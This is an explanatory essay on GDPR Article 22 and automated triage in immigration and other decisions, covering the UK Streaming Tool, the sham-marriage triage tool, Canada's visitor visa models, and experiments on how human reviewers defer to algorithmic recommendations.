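# Meaningful human involvement in automated triage, and the rights to object and to an explanation

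## Triage systems and the legal rights of the people they sort

A triage system is software that scores or sorts people's cases and so determines how, how quickly or by whom an organisation handles each one. Governments and companies use these systems when they receive more applications, claims or files than their staff can read closely. European data protection law gives people special rights against automated decisions, but most of those rights do not apply if a human took a real part in the decision. Triage is hard to classify under this rule because a person often makes the final decision, but the software's output affects how closely that person examines the case.

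Before August 2020, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used software called the Streaming Tool to rate visa applications red, amber or green for risk. Suppose it rated a woman's application red, partly because of her nationality, and an official then read her file, refused the visa and signed the letter. According to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge*, officials examined high-risk applications more intensively and with more scepticism, took longer over them and refused them much more often. This is one side's account, since barristers from those chambers acted against the Home Office.

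She could find out very little about how this happened. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office admitted keeping a list of countries it considered riskier but would not name them. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove, a legal non-profit, learned how the tool sorted people only after what the Digital Freedom Fund (2020) called a lengthy process. An applicant working alone had little hope of doing the same.

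She could dispute the refusal itself by answering whatever reasons the official gave, but disputing the red rating was harder. JCWI did challenge the tool directly, alleging discrimination under the Equality Act 2010 and irrationality under common law, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). Neither ground comes from the law on automated decisions. The Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020, before any court had ruled on it.

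### Terms, and where triage happens

This applicant was hurt by routing, the step that assigns a case to one stream of handling, such as quick approval or close scrutiny. The terms "data subject" and "controller" come from the EU's main data protection law, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR. The applicant is the data subject, the person whose data an organisation processes and whose case it decides. The Home Office is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data and is legally responsible for that processing.

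Profiling, in the same law, means automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone, for example to predict their reliability, behaviour or economic situation. A risk rating for visa applicants fits that definition, but a triage system that only puts incomplete forms at the back of the queue probably does not. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of European data protection regulators, took the view that human involvement "does not necessarily take the activity out of the definition" of profiling.

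The most important distinction is between partially and solely automated decisions. In a partially automated decision, software does some of the sorting or judging and a human does the rest. A solely automated decision is one that an organisation takes without meaningful human involvement, even if somebody formally signs it. Whether the visa refusal was solely automated therefore depends on what the official did before signing it.

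Triage systems are also used outside immigration. The Dutch government ran a system to detect fraud in benefit requests, which the Dutch data protection authority found discriminatory because it factored in the dual nationality of people requesting childcare benefits. *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022) describes that case among more than 70 rulings, enforcement decisions and pieces of guidance, many of them about credit scoring and platforms that assign shifts and penalties to gig workers. Employers use software to screen job candidates before anyone reads an application. Hospitals can use it to rank referrals or scans by urgency, which is closest to the original meaning of "triage".

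### Article 22 and its history

The central European rule is Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22(1) gives a data subject "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Article 22(2) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

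Under the third paragraph, a controller that relies on contract or consent must protect the person's interests. At a minimum, the person must be able to get human intervention, give their own side of the case and contest the outcome. This minimum does not apply directly where the controller relies on the exception for decisions authorised by law. Instead, the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards. Immigration and welfare offices will often rely on a statute for triage, and the people they sort then have to look in that statute for their rights.

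The rule is much older than the software it now governs. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), which became law the following year, contained a version of it. Article 2 barred courts from basing any decision that assessed human behaviour on an automated profile of the person. Administrative and private decisions could use such a profile, but not as their *seul fondement* (sole basis). The word "solely" in today's law goes back to that phrase.

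Article 3 of the same French text gave everyone the right to know and to contest the information and reasoning in automated processing whose results an organisation used against them. Outside the courts, the French ban applied only when automated processing was the "sole basis" for a decision, but Article 3 had no such condition. As worded, it let a person ask for the reasoning and dispute it even if a computer had only scored their file and an official had then refused it.

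The EU took up the idea in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) traces that article to the French law and gives the European Commission's reasons for it. One was that people lose the ability to influence decisions about themselves when institutions decide purely on their "data shadow". The Commission also feared that officials would give too much weight to a computer's result because of its "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and so abdicate their responsibility. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. Although this second concern is about humans who take part in a decision and defer to the machine, the article applied only to decisions "based solely" on automated processing.

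Bygrave argued that "solely" could not have its strictest meaning, because people write every program and no decision would then qualify. On Bygrave's reading, the word covers cases where "a person fails to actively exercise any real influence on the outcome", including decisions formally attributed to someone who never assessed the computer's result. People now usually call this rubber-stamping or nominal review.

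Regulators and courts seldom enforced Article 15, and EU countries wrote it into national law in different ways. Belgium treated it as a prohibition, while Sweden gave people a right to opt out. Article 22 replaced it when the GDPR took effect in 2018, with a few changes, including a new exception for explicit consent. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna read Article 22 as also covering automated decisions that involve no profiling, though Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) note in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* that scholars dispute this.

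Scholars argued longest over whether Article 22 was a prohibition or, as its wording suggests, a right that people must choose to exercise. If it is a right, a controller can run its system until somebody objects, and people who do not know that software scored them will never object. Under a prohibition, the controller needs one of the three exceptions before it starts. Thouvenin and colleagues argued that the article is a right, against the majority of scholars. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) held that it is "a prohibition in principle", which a controller can breach whether or not anyone has invoked it.

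### The gap that "solely" leaves

Whether or not Article 22 is a prohibition, it applies only to solely automated decisions, and most triage keeps a human somewhere in the process. Thouvenin and colleagues argue that the article does not cover decision-support systems. They cite an Austrian case about software that estimated job seekers' chances of finding work. The Austrian Federal Administrative Court remarked that Article 22 prohibits automated decision-making in general, but found that the prohibition did not apply because this system only supported human decisions. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna found that some human involvement, often limited, was also enough for courts elsewhere in Europe to decide that a system fell outside the article.

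The limit is reasonable in that Article 22 exists largely to get a person to look at the case, and someone whose case a person has already judged has received that. But this argument depends on the quality of the human judgement. European regulators say that a controller cannot escape Article 22 by having someone rubber-stamp a machine's output without the authority or competence to change it, and courts have had to work out tests for distinguishing rubber-stamping from real judgement. Someone reading the regulators' own introductions might never learn this. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes automated processing as processing without human intervention, and the UK ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* refers to decisions "without any human involvement". A refused applicant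 who read either page and then saw an official's signature on the decision would probably conclude that the rules could not help them.

Triage adds a complication because the amount of human attention varies from case to case within one system. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, examine decision processes that combine manual and automated stages, and point out that a controller may in effect automate decisions for only some groups of people. A controller can truthfully say that its staff review applications even when one stream of applicants gets hardly any review.

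The work may also be split between organisations, as it was in the case that led to the 2023 judgment. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what it held, the agency told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused on grounds of trade secrecy to say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its clients made the decisions. The German court hearing her case recognised that, on that view, SCHUFA would owe her no explanation because it did not decide, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how the score had been produced.

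The CJEU closed that gap by holding that producing a score is itself a solely automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it, so Article 22 applies to the scoring agency. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It is less clear how far this ruling helps people in other triage systems. Campaigners said a red visa rating made refusal much more likely, but that is a weaker link than refusal in almost all cases.

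The law still protects people whose cases fall outside Article 22. The ICO's *What if Article 22 doesn't apply to our processing?* says controllers must still follow the general data protection principles and have a lawful basis for their processing. The Dutch authority used one of those principles, fairness, against the benefits system. But these general duties do not give an individual a specific right to make someone reconsider their case.

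### Three legal models

Legislators have since moved away from the EU's approach in two directions, as the table shows.

| Model | Where | Starting position | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition with exceptions | EU, Article 22 GDPR | No solely automated significant decisions unless contract, law or explicit consent allows them | Human intervention, a chance to give their view and a way to contest, or the safeguards in the authorising law |
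| Permission with safeguards | UK, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, since 5 February 2026 | Such decisions are generally lawful, with tighter limits for sensitive data | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest |
| Notice with opt-out | California, privacy regulations for businesses, with compliance due by 1 January 2027 | A business may use the technology if it gives notice first | A right to opt out, with exceptions |

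The British change is the most recent of these to take effect. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes it as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive framework built on safeguards, and notes that it is not retroactive. Unlike the EU text, the new UK GDPR text defines a solely automated decision as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". California's rules also apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Under all three models, a controller can therefore avoid the special rules by showing enough human involvement.

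The EU text may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would have changed the structure of Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that national governments appeared to have removed that change from an early compromise text. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the governments settled their negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament still had to agree on its own before talks could begin.

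### Four different rights

The law distinguishes at least four things a person might ask for, though people often group them together as "challenging the algorithm". Getting one of them does not mean getting the others.

The right to object, in the strict sense, applies to the processing of data. It is in Article 21 of the GDPR, in the same section as Article 22, which covers automated decisions. A person can object to certain kinds of processing, on grounds relating to their own situation, even before any decision is made. Unlike Article 22, Article 21 is not limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so the right still applies if a human reviews the case later.

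Contesting comes later, when the person tells the controller that the decision is wrong and asks for it to be changed. A request for human intervention is more modest, asking only that a person take part. Article 22 lists the two separately, and a controller could grant human intervention without changing the decision, by having an employee look at the file and confirm the outcome. Bygrave thought that under the 1995 Directive, a controller facing a successful objection to an automated decision had to review its criteria critically but did not have to change them.

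An explanation does not itself change a decision, but it gives the person intelligible reasons, which they may need to use the other three rights well. Of the four rights, it has the weakest basis in Article 22, whose third paragraph does not mention it. Recital 71 in the GDPR's preamble, which the German data protection consultancy DATUREX reproduces online, lists "an explanation of the decision reached" alongside human intervention and challenge. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding on their own. The binding text is in Article 15, which entitles a person facing a solely automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

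An official had already judged the visa applicant's case, so a right to human intervention would have given her a second official, who might well have seen the same red rating. She could have contested the refusal, but only by answering the reasons in the letter. She could not have objected to the rating, or argued that it had biased the official's judgement, without knowing that it existed.

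## How triage software decides which cases people examine

The red rating in the visa case came from one step in a longer process. Most triage systems take in data, calculate a score, compare it with a threshold and send the case to a stream. A reviewer then sees some version of the result and decides the case, and the organisation may use that decision to adjust later scores. People can intervene at every step, but at several steps they can only change how the system treats everybody, not just one applicant.

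### From application to decision

Triage software starts with the information on a form and often adds data about other people. Britain's Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration examined the Home Office's Streaming Tool while it was still in use. According to the inspector's report, *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, the tool combined details such as nationality, age, occupation and travel history with a year of data on "immigration harm" linked to particular groups of applicants. An official could check and correct an applicant's own details, but that would not have changed the data about the group.

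The software then turns the data into a score. It may add up points for each factor, as the Streaming Tool did, or apply a statistical model trained on past cases. People choose the factors in advance, along with the weights in a points system, and the software scores each application automatically.

The software converts the score into a category by comparing it with a threshold that managers set. The threshold can depend on how many staff they have as well as on risk. Two applicants with almost identical scores can fall on opposite sides of it.

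Routing determines how much time a case gets, who handles it and which checks apply. In Sheffield, inspectors found that junior officials handled green and amber applications from students and workers, while more senior officials handled the red ones. Staff may be able to move a misrouted case by hand, but they have to notice the mistake first, and a stream designed for quick approval leaves little time for that.

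A reviewer whose screen shows a red label without reasons cannot check whether the label is right, and automation bias may lead them to follow it anyway. Managers could remove that influence by hiding the label, but red cases would still get more time than green ones.

Reviewers usually have the formal power to depart from the software's output, but how often they do so depends partly on the organisation's rules. If approving a case flagged red requires a manager's signature and refusing it does not, a busy reviewer has a reason to refuse.

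Finally, decisions and enforcement records can feed into later scores. The Home Office updated the Streaming Tool's risk data every quarter. In a statement reported by DIGIT, a technology news site, JCWI called the result a "vicious circle" in which biased enforcement kept the same countries on the suspect list. Even unbiased officials find problems in the red files they check closely and miss similar ones in green files, so the data can appear to confirm the original routing. Staff can interrupt this cycle by choosing different data or by checking some green files just as closely. Canada's government told parliament that its immigration systems do not learn automatically (openparliament.ca, 2024). People therefore decide when to update them, but an update based on past decisions could still carry over the biases in those decisions.

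### An invented example

In this invented example, an office receives 10,000 applications, 6,000 from group A and 4,000 from group B. Software sends 8,000 to a green stream, where officials spend one minute on each and refuse 2%. The other 2,000 go to a red stream, where officials spend 20 minutes on each and refuse 45%. Within each stream, officials refuse applications from both groups at the same rate.

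| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Sent to red | 600 (10%) | 1,400 (35%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Refused in red | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Refused in green | 108 | 52 | 160 |
| Total refused | 378 (6.3%) | 682 (17.05%) | 1,060 (10.6%) |

The green stream contains 80% of the applications but takes only 8,000 of the 48,000 minutes staff spend, about 17%. Staff spend an average of 2.9 minutes on a group A application and 7.65 minutes on a group B application. Moving another 1,000 applications into red would add about 317 hours of work, so the office cannot lower its threshold much without hiring people.

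Group B's refusal rate is 2.7 times group A's. The difference comes entirely from the share of each group in the red stream, since both groups have the same refusal rate within each stream. These figures do not establish that the routing caused the gap.

If the software sorted well and a 20-minute examination of every green file would still find only 2% that deserved refusal, examining everyone equally would leave the gap unchanged, because group B did submit more applications that failed the rules. If instead 45% of the green files would fail a 20-minute examination, and the one-minute check misses nearly all of them, equal examination would refuse 45% of both groups, and routing would account for the whole gap. Every number in the table is consistent with both possibilities and with many in between. For example, if 10% of green files would fail a full examination, the two groups' refusal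 rates under equal examination would be 13.5% and 22.25%.

The red label could also make officials stricter, leading them to refuse borderline files they would have approved without it. Equal refusal rates within the red stream do not rule this out, because the label could affect both groups in the same way. The office needs to know how the same file would have been decided in the other stream, which it could estimate by re-routing some files at random. If it instead fed its refusals back into the scores, the software would treat group B as 2.7 times as risky, whichever explanation was true.

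### Five complications for Article 22

In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale identify five complications in applying Article 22 to multi-stage processes. They use their own stylised examples, but the invented office can illustrate all five complications.

1. Automation can be selective. This office spends an average of 4.8 minutes on each application, yet most applicants get one minute. The 160 people refused in the green stream have the best grounds to complain that no human really considered their case, and the average conceals them.

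2. It is unclear where to locate the decision. If it is the red rating, software made it alone. If it is the refusal, an official made it after 20 minutes with the file.

3. The law does not make clear whether an effect is significant because it could happen or only because it did. All 2,000 people in the red stream faced a much higher chance of refusal, but 1,100 of them got their visas. If only actual effects count, the office cannot know when it routes a case whether Article 22 will apply to it.

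4. An early automated step can rule out an outcome before a human gets involved. Suppose the red queue takes six weeks and an applicant needs to travel in four. An official may read the file carefully and approve it, but the trip is already lost.

5. Concentrating on the final step draws attention away from the earlier ones. Someone auditing this office's red refusals might find careful reasoning in every letter and never ask why group B's applications were 3.5 times as likely to go to red.

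Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar who reviewed the paper for Jotwell, thought the fifth complication was perhaps the most significant, because earlier automated steps shape the choices open to whoever decides last. Hildebrandt's example is software that estimates how much a person will pay. Its estimates may inform human decisions about insurance, housing, credit or recruitment, and so fall outside Article 22. Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could find interpretations that were clear, fair and consistent across many realistic cases.

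### Locating the decision

Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, argued that an automated ranking, result or score can itself be a decision, even if a human makes another one afterwards. The GDPR does not define "decision", but according to its preamble, one "may include a measure". Davis and Schwemer also thought it absurd that a controller could avoid Article 22 by adding a human whose involvement made no practical difference.

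They acknowledged the objection that their reading could make the word "solely" redundant. If every recommendation is a decision, then nearly every decision-support system makes solely automated decisions. Bygrave, whom they cite, defined decisions more narrowly, distinguishing them from stages that "prepare, support, complement or head off decision making". The SCHUFA ruling later that year went some way towards the broader reading.

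Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, expects that ruling to be hard to apply in other areas. She studied European migration and asylum systems and found that automation mostly "segments" decision-making, taking over parts of it without replacing the official. She therefore proposes asking what the software automates and for what purpose. Her three categories are managing an office's cases, flagging people as suspects, and generating evidence.

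Palmiotto's example of case management is the British scheme for EU citizens who wanted to stay after Brexit, whose software sent complex applications to more senior caseworkers. The European Commission considered such systems low risk because it reasoned that officials who received the wrong cases would redirect them. Palmiotto agrees that these systems do not make solely automated decisions, but notes that a hospital patient coded green instead of red can come to serious harm. Flagging suspects is more intrusive because it sets off interviews or investigations. The same red label can both route a case and flag a suspect, so an organisation's description of its tool as workload management does not establish how the tool affects applicants.

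In *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, Mike (2026) would extend the law further, arguing that a series of automated steps can together trigger Article 22 if their combined effect on someone's livelihood, credit or access to services is serious enough. Being flagged or ranked lower would count if it changed the person's standing in the system and their future opportunities, but simply not being chosen for one transaction would not. By this test, a red rating that an office deletes after one application matters less than one that also affects the person's next application. This seems to me more useful than looking for one decisive moment, but it requires evidence about what happens to a rating afterwards, which applicants rarely have.

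### Britain's visa Streaming Tool

The Streaming Tool automatically sorted applications into three streams, and an official decided each application. Palmiotto quotes the Home Office's defence that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Approval rates still differed greatly between streams. When the Chief Inspector visited the Croydon visa centre in August 2019, staff reported approving 99.5% of African visitor applications rated green and 55% of those rated red.

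Officials could override a red rating. The inspector watched one official grant two linked red applications after accepting the evidence of work and income. A Home Office review of Indian applications in 2018 found that officials had approved 65% of the red ones, and concluded that the criteria "could be tighter". Many people who qualified for a visa therefore went through closer examination.

The approval rules favoured agreement with the tool. Officials needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, or to refuse a green one unless further checks or adverse information had come in, so they had to know the rating. Home Office guidance warned against setting expected approval rates for each stream because they might cause unconscious bias, yet its review rules stated that green cases "should normally fall to be issued". At every centre where ICIBI asked about the tool, some staff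 worried that colleagues relied on it too much and were losing the skill of assessing risk themselves.

*Visas* (Malhotra, 2024), a ministerial answer to parliament, stated that the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS) had replaced the withdrawn Streaming Tool for visit visas and that neither system used AI. CARS sorts applications by complexity instead of risk. For example, the Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution* (2025) requires staff to use it to route student applications as "complex" or "non-complex" based on personal attributes. ICIBI's *An inspection of visit visa operations*, covering December 2022 and January 2023, found that the visit visa version appeared to comply with equality law. ICIBI's *An inspection of overstayers*, carried out in 2025, reported that the Home Office still maintained that CARS was not a decision-making tool, much as it had said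 of the Streaming Tool.

### Britain's marriage-investigation tool

British registrars must refer a proposed marriage to the Home Office if it involves someone subject to immigration control. The Home Office then decides whether to investigate it as a sham, which is a marriage between people who have no genuine relationship and want to get around immigration rules. Maxwell, in *The Home Office Laboratory*, dates automated triage of these referrals to at least 2015 and says it uses eight risk factors. The Home Office has disclosed three of them: the couple's age difference, the number of trips they have taken together, and the registrar's observations of unusual behaviour. The software's inputs can therefore include a registrar's personal impressions.

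According to the Home Office's *Marriage investigations* (2025), software currently triages referrals from England and Wales, while staff apply the same factors by hand to those from Scotland and Northern Ireland. Couples who pass can marry after the normal 28-day notice period. If a couple fails, the Home Office may extend the period to 70 days, "after additional scrutiny from a decision maker". The guidance mentions that scrutiny only for couples who fail, so passes in England and Wales appear to be automated.

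Officials who take over a failed case know that triage found grounds for "reasonable suspicion". They interview the couple and decide whether the couple cooperated and whether the relationship is genuine. A couple who do not cooperate cannot marry on that notice, though they can give notice again.

Registrars referred 107,432 cases between 2016 and 2022, according to figures obtained by openDemocracy. The Home Office extended about 15,000 of them and found 1,319 sham marriages. Even if all the shams were among the extended cases, they made up only about 9% of those cases. The figures cannot show how many shams passed triage, because nobody investigated the couples who passed.

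Couples with a Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian partner failed at rates of 20% to 25%, compared with about 10% for couples with an Indian partner, although nationality is not an input. The Home Office trained the model on the outcomes of past investigations, and Binns, an expert witness in *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* in the First-tier Tribunal, explained how this could reproduce bias. If officials had investigated some couples more rigorously, they would have found more shams among them, and the model would have learned to rate such couples as riskier. Binns added that real differences in the number of shams could also explain the figures. He said the disclosed material could not show which explanation was right, and the invented office has the same problem.

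The tribunal accepted in 2023 that there would be some indirect discrimination, but it let the Home Office keep the remaining factors secret. It reasoned that the process was not solely automated and that the investigation, not the triage, determined a couple's outcome. By treating the final step as the decision, the tribunal gave little weight to the delay and interviews that result from failing triage. The Upper Tribunal dismissed a further appeal in 2024, as New Law Journal reported. The referral scheme was still running in May 2026, according to another ministerial answer, *Sham Marriage* (Norris, 2026).

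### Canada's visitor visas

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), uses models to sort visitor visa applications and automatically approve the eligibility part of straightforward ones. It began triaging online applications from China and India in 2018. It added a third model for all other countries in January 2022, according to *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, a 2025 government briefing note. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) lists people whom Canada has approved to visit in the past ten years among those who may qualify for automatic eligibility approval.

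An officer who receives one of these routine files finds eligibility already approved. The officer then assesses admissibility, including matters such as criminal records and security, and makes the final decision. Officers assess eligibility themselves for other files, which the software sorts by complexity. When IRCC (2022) announced the expansion, it said the system "never refuses or recommends refusing applications".

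That limit stops the software from refusing anyone outright, but the sorting can still affect who gets refused. Applicants the software does not approve face a fuller examination, as in the invented office's red stream. Meurrens on Immigration's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, a lawyer's account based on released government documents, adds that an officer who knows an application's tier might be "implicitly swayed" by it. The department has recognised a similar danger in a separate tool that looks for patterns of past fraud. The 2024 edition of IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* describes a two-step human process meant to stop officers from refusing an application just because that tool flagged it.

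Other governments fully automate some approvals. Palmiotto reports that Norway does so for some family immigration and citizenship applications, and that the EU designed its travel authorisation system, ETIAS, to approve travellers automatically when its checks find nothing. She cites Binns and Veale's argument that Article 22 of the GDPR covers favourable decisions too. The EU's parallel rule for law enforcement refers to "adverse" legal effects, but Article 22 does not use that word.

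Canada was still using automated triage in 2026. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists the visitor visa model among its current tools, and the department adopted a formal AI strategy that year. By then its automated systems had assessed more than seven million applications, according to The Manitoban's *AI use in immigration processing*. In *Modernizing Immigration Refugees and Citizenship Canada System for Clients* (2025), IRCC told a parliamentary committee that staff continuously check whether the tools' results match those of applications that people reviewed in full.

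## What human reviewers do with machine outputs, and how to test it

An official who signs a visa refusal may have weighed the evidence or simply confirmed a red label, and the refusal letter looks much the same either way. Experiments give mixed evidence on whether people defer more to machines than to other people. There is stronger evidence that a recommendation from either source influences reviewers, even when they have the information to see that it is wrong.

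### How review becomes nominal

Reviewers can slide into confirming a machine's output without anyone intending it. The simplest cause is lack of time. ICO's *Key findings*, part of the British data protection regulator's 2026 report on recruitment tools, describes a company that gets around 10,000 applications for 100 roles, which one recruiter would need more than 20 weeks to read at five minutes each. The ICO saw a tension between efficiency and real review, most clearly when employers were rejecting people. This is unsurprising, since reading the rejected applications closely takes most of the time the software was supposed to save.

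Targets further discourage reviewers from overruling the software if that takes longer than agreeing with it. Suppose a reviewer has to close 60 cases in a 7.5-hour day. Confirming the software's output takes 5 minutes, and changing it takes 25, because the reviewer must write a justification and find a manager to sign it. Confirming all 60 would take five hours. Each change adds 20 minutes, so the remaining two and a half hours allow seven changes. If the software is wrong in more than seven cases, or about 12%, the reviewer cannot correct every error and still meet the target. These numbers are invented, but British visa officials did need a manager's approval to grant an application rated red.

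Some reviewers also lack the knowledge to disagree with the software, or prefer to avoid blame. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes a warning that people may rubber-stamp a decision because they lack "the time, context or skills" to judge the case, and adds that some may follow the computer to minimise their own responsibility. Reviewers can blame the software if they confirm a red flag that turns out to be wrong, but not if they override one that was right. *Human Oversight* (2025), a TechDispatch briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, lists as mistaken the assumption that human operators know what to do.

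The order of information on the screen also matters. A reviewer who sees the score first reads the file with an answer already in mind, and may look mainly for evidence that supports it. Psychologists call the effect of an initial number on later estimates anchoring. It affects even people with plenty of time and no target to meet, so hiring more reviewers would not remove it.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

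Automation bias, in the strict sense, means following a machine's output despite contrary evidence. It lets the software's errors through no matter whom they affect. Selective adherence means following the machine's advice when it fits a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, and questioning it otherwise. Reviewers who do this may correct many errors, but fewer of those that hurt a stereotyped group.

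Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both in three Dutch experiments published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance and evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert.

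The second experiment, with 904 people, produced the same null result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again the source of the advice, algorithm or person, made no significant difference.

In the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, the researchers again found no automation bias, but this time no selective adherence either. The experiment took place shortly after the scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to the danger. If they are right, the effect might weaken as memories of the scandal fade.

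Their test for automation bias compared two sources of advice, so the null result does not rule out that people follow both too readily. An applicant wrongly rated red is no better off because the official would have deferred just as much to a colleague.

### Recruiters, bankers and teachers

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants for a job or a loan. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done an arithmetic task or played a game about repaying money, so the researchers could pay the professionals according to how well a chosen applicant had done.

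In this experiment, 460 professionals chose without help, 474 got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 got advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told people in the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed neither model closely, and they were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Even when the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

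The advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals favoured women when they had no model, showed no such preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the generic model. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians. Reviewers who often ignored the advice still carried its bias into their decisions, so frequent disagreement with a tool does not prove that reviewers are independent of it.

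Gaudeul and colleagues found mixed evidence of selective adherence. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally with and without a model, which counts against the idea that a model's advice lets people act more on their prejudices. But people followed the generic model more often when it reflected their own preferences. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the model.

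Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much stronger deference. They had 528 people screen CVs with simulated large language models that had different levels of racial bias. The candidates for the 16 jobs were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). People who worked alone or with an unbiased model chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates.

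People's choices matched the preferences of a moderately biased model, whether it favoured white or non-white candidates. HR Dive reported that when the model was severely biased, their choices were only slightly less biased than its recommendations. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, cites the experiment's finding that people selected the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time.

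The difference between 55% and 90% is probably due in large part to the files. Wilson and colleagues' candidates were equally qualified, so nothing in their CVs contradicted the recommendation and following it seemed harmless. Strictly, automation bias means following a recommendation despite contrary evidence, so this behaviour does not qualify. Gaudeul and colleagues' applicants differed in education, income, age and interview score, which gave people reasons to disagree. If this is the explanation, a biased triage tool will do most harm in cases where the file does not clearly favour either decision.

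Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The proposed mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one, which deserved a 2. The researchers randomly told teachers that either a colleague or an AI system had proposed the mark, then asked what mark they would give.

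When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had proposed it gave marks that were on average 1.39 points away from the fair mark, compared with 1.59 points for teachers who thought an AI had proposed it. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened this gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

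The effect is small, and it comes from a survey where each teacher marked one exercise and nothing depended on the result. But the teachers were slower to correct harsh outputs when they came from an AI, and a red rating or a rejection is a harsh output. Both groups also stayed well short of the fair mark, even with the answers already checked for them. Seeing a proposed mark at all seems to account for more of the remaining error than believing that a machine proposed it.

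Goulas and colleagues think that teachers deferred to the harsh AI because harshness made it look competent. The evidence for this explanation is weaker, because teachers reported their opinion of the grader only after choosing a mark, and on average they rated human graders as more able than the AI in both scenarios. Deference was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though some of the differences between groups were uncertain. An office should at least avoid assuming that its most technically confident staff will be its best reviewers.

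### Explanations, warnings and delayed scores

Showing reviewers why the software produced its output can reassure them without helping them check it. In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported a more hopeful result in 2023 from five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that sometimes gave wrong answers. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. On this view, people accept advice when verifying it takes more effort than it seems worth. If a note says that a bank statement covers two months instead of the required six, a visa official can settle the matter by looking at the statement, but a list of statistical weights gives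 the official no such page to check.

Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment cannot settle the question because no group received advice without an explanation. Both models came with a breakdown of how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. The generic model still influenced people, even though its breakdown openly showed the grades for gender and nationality.

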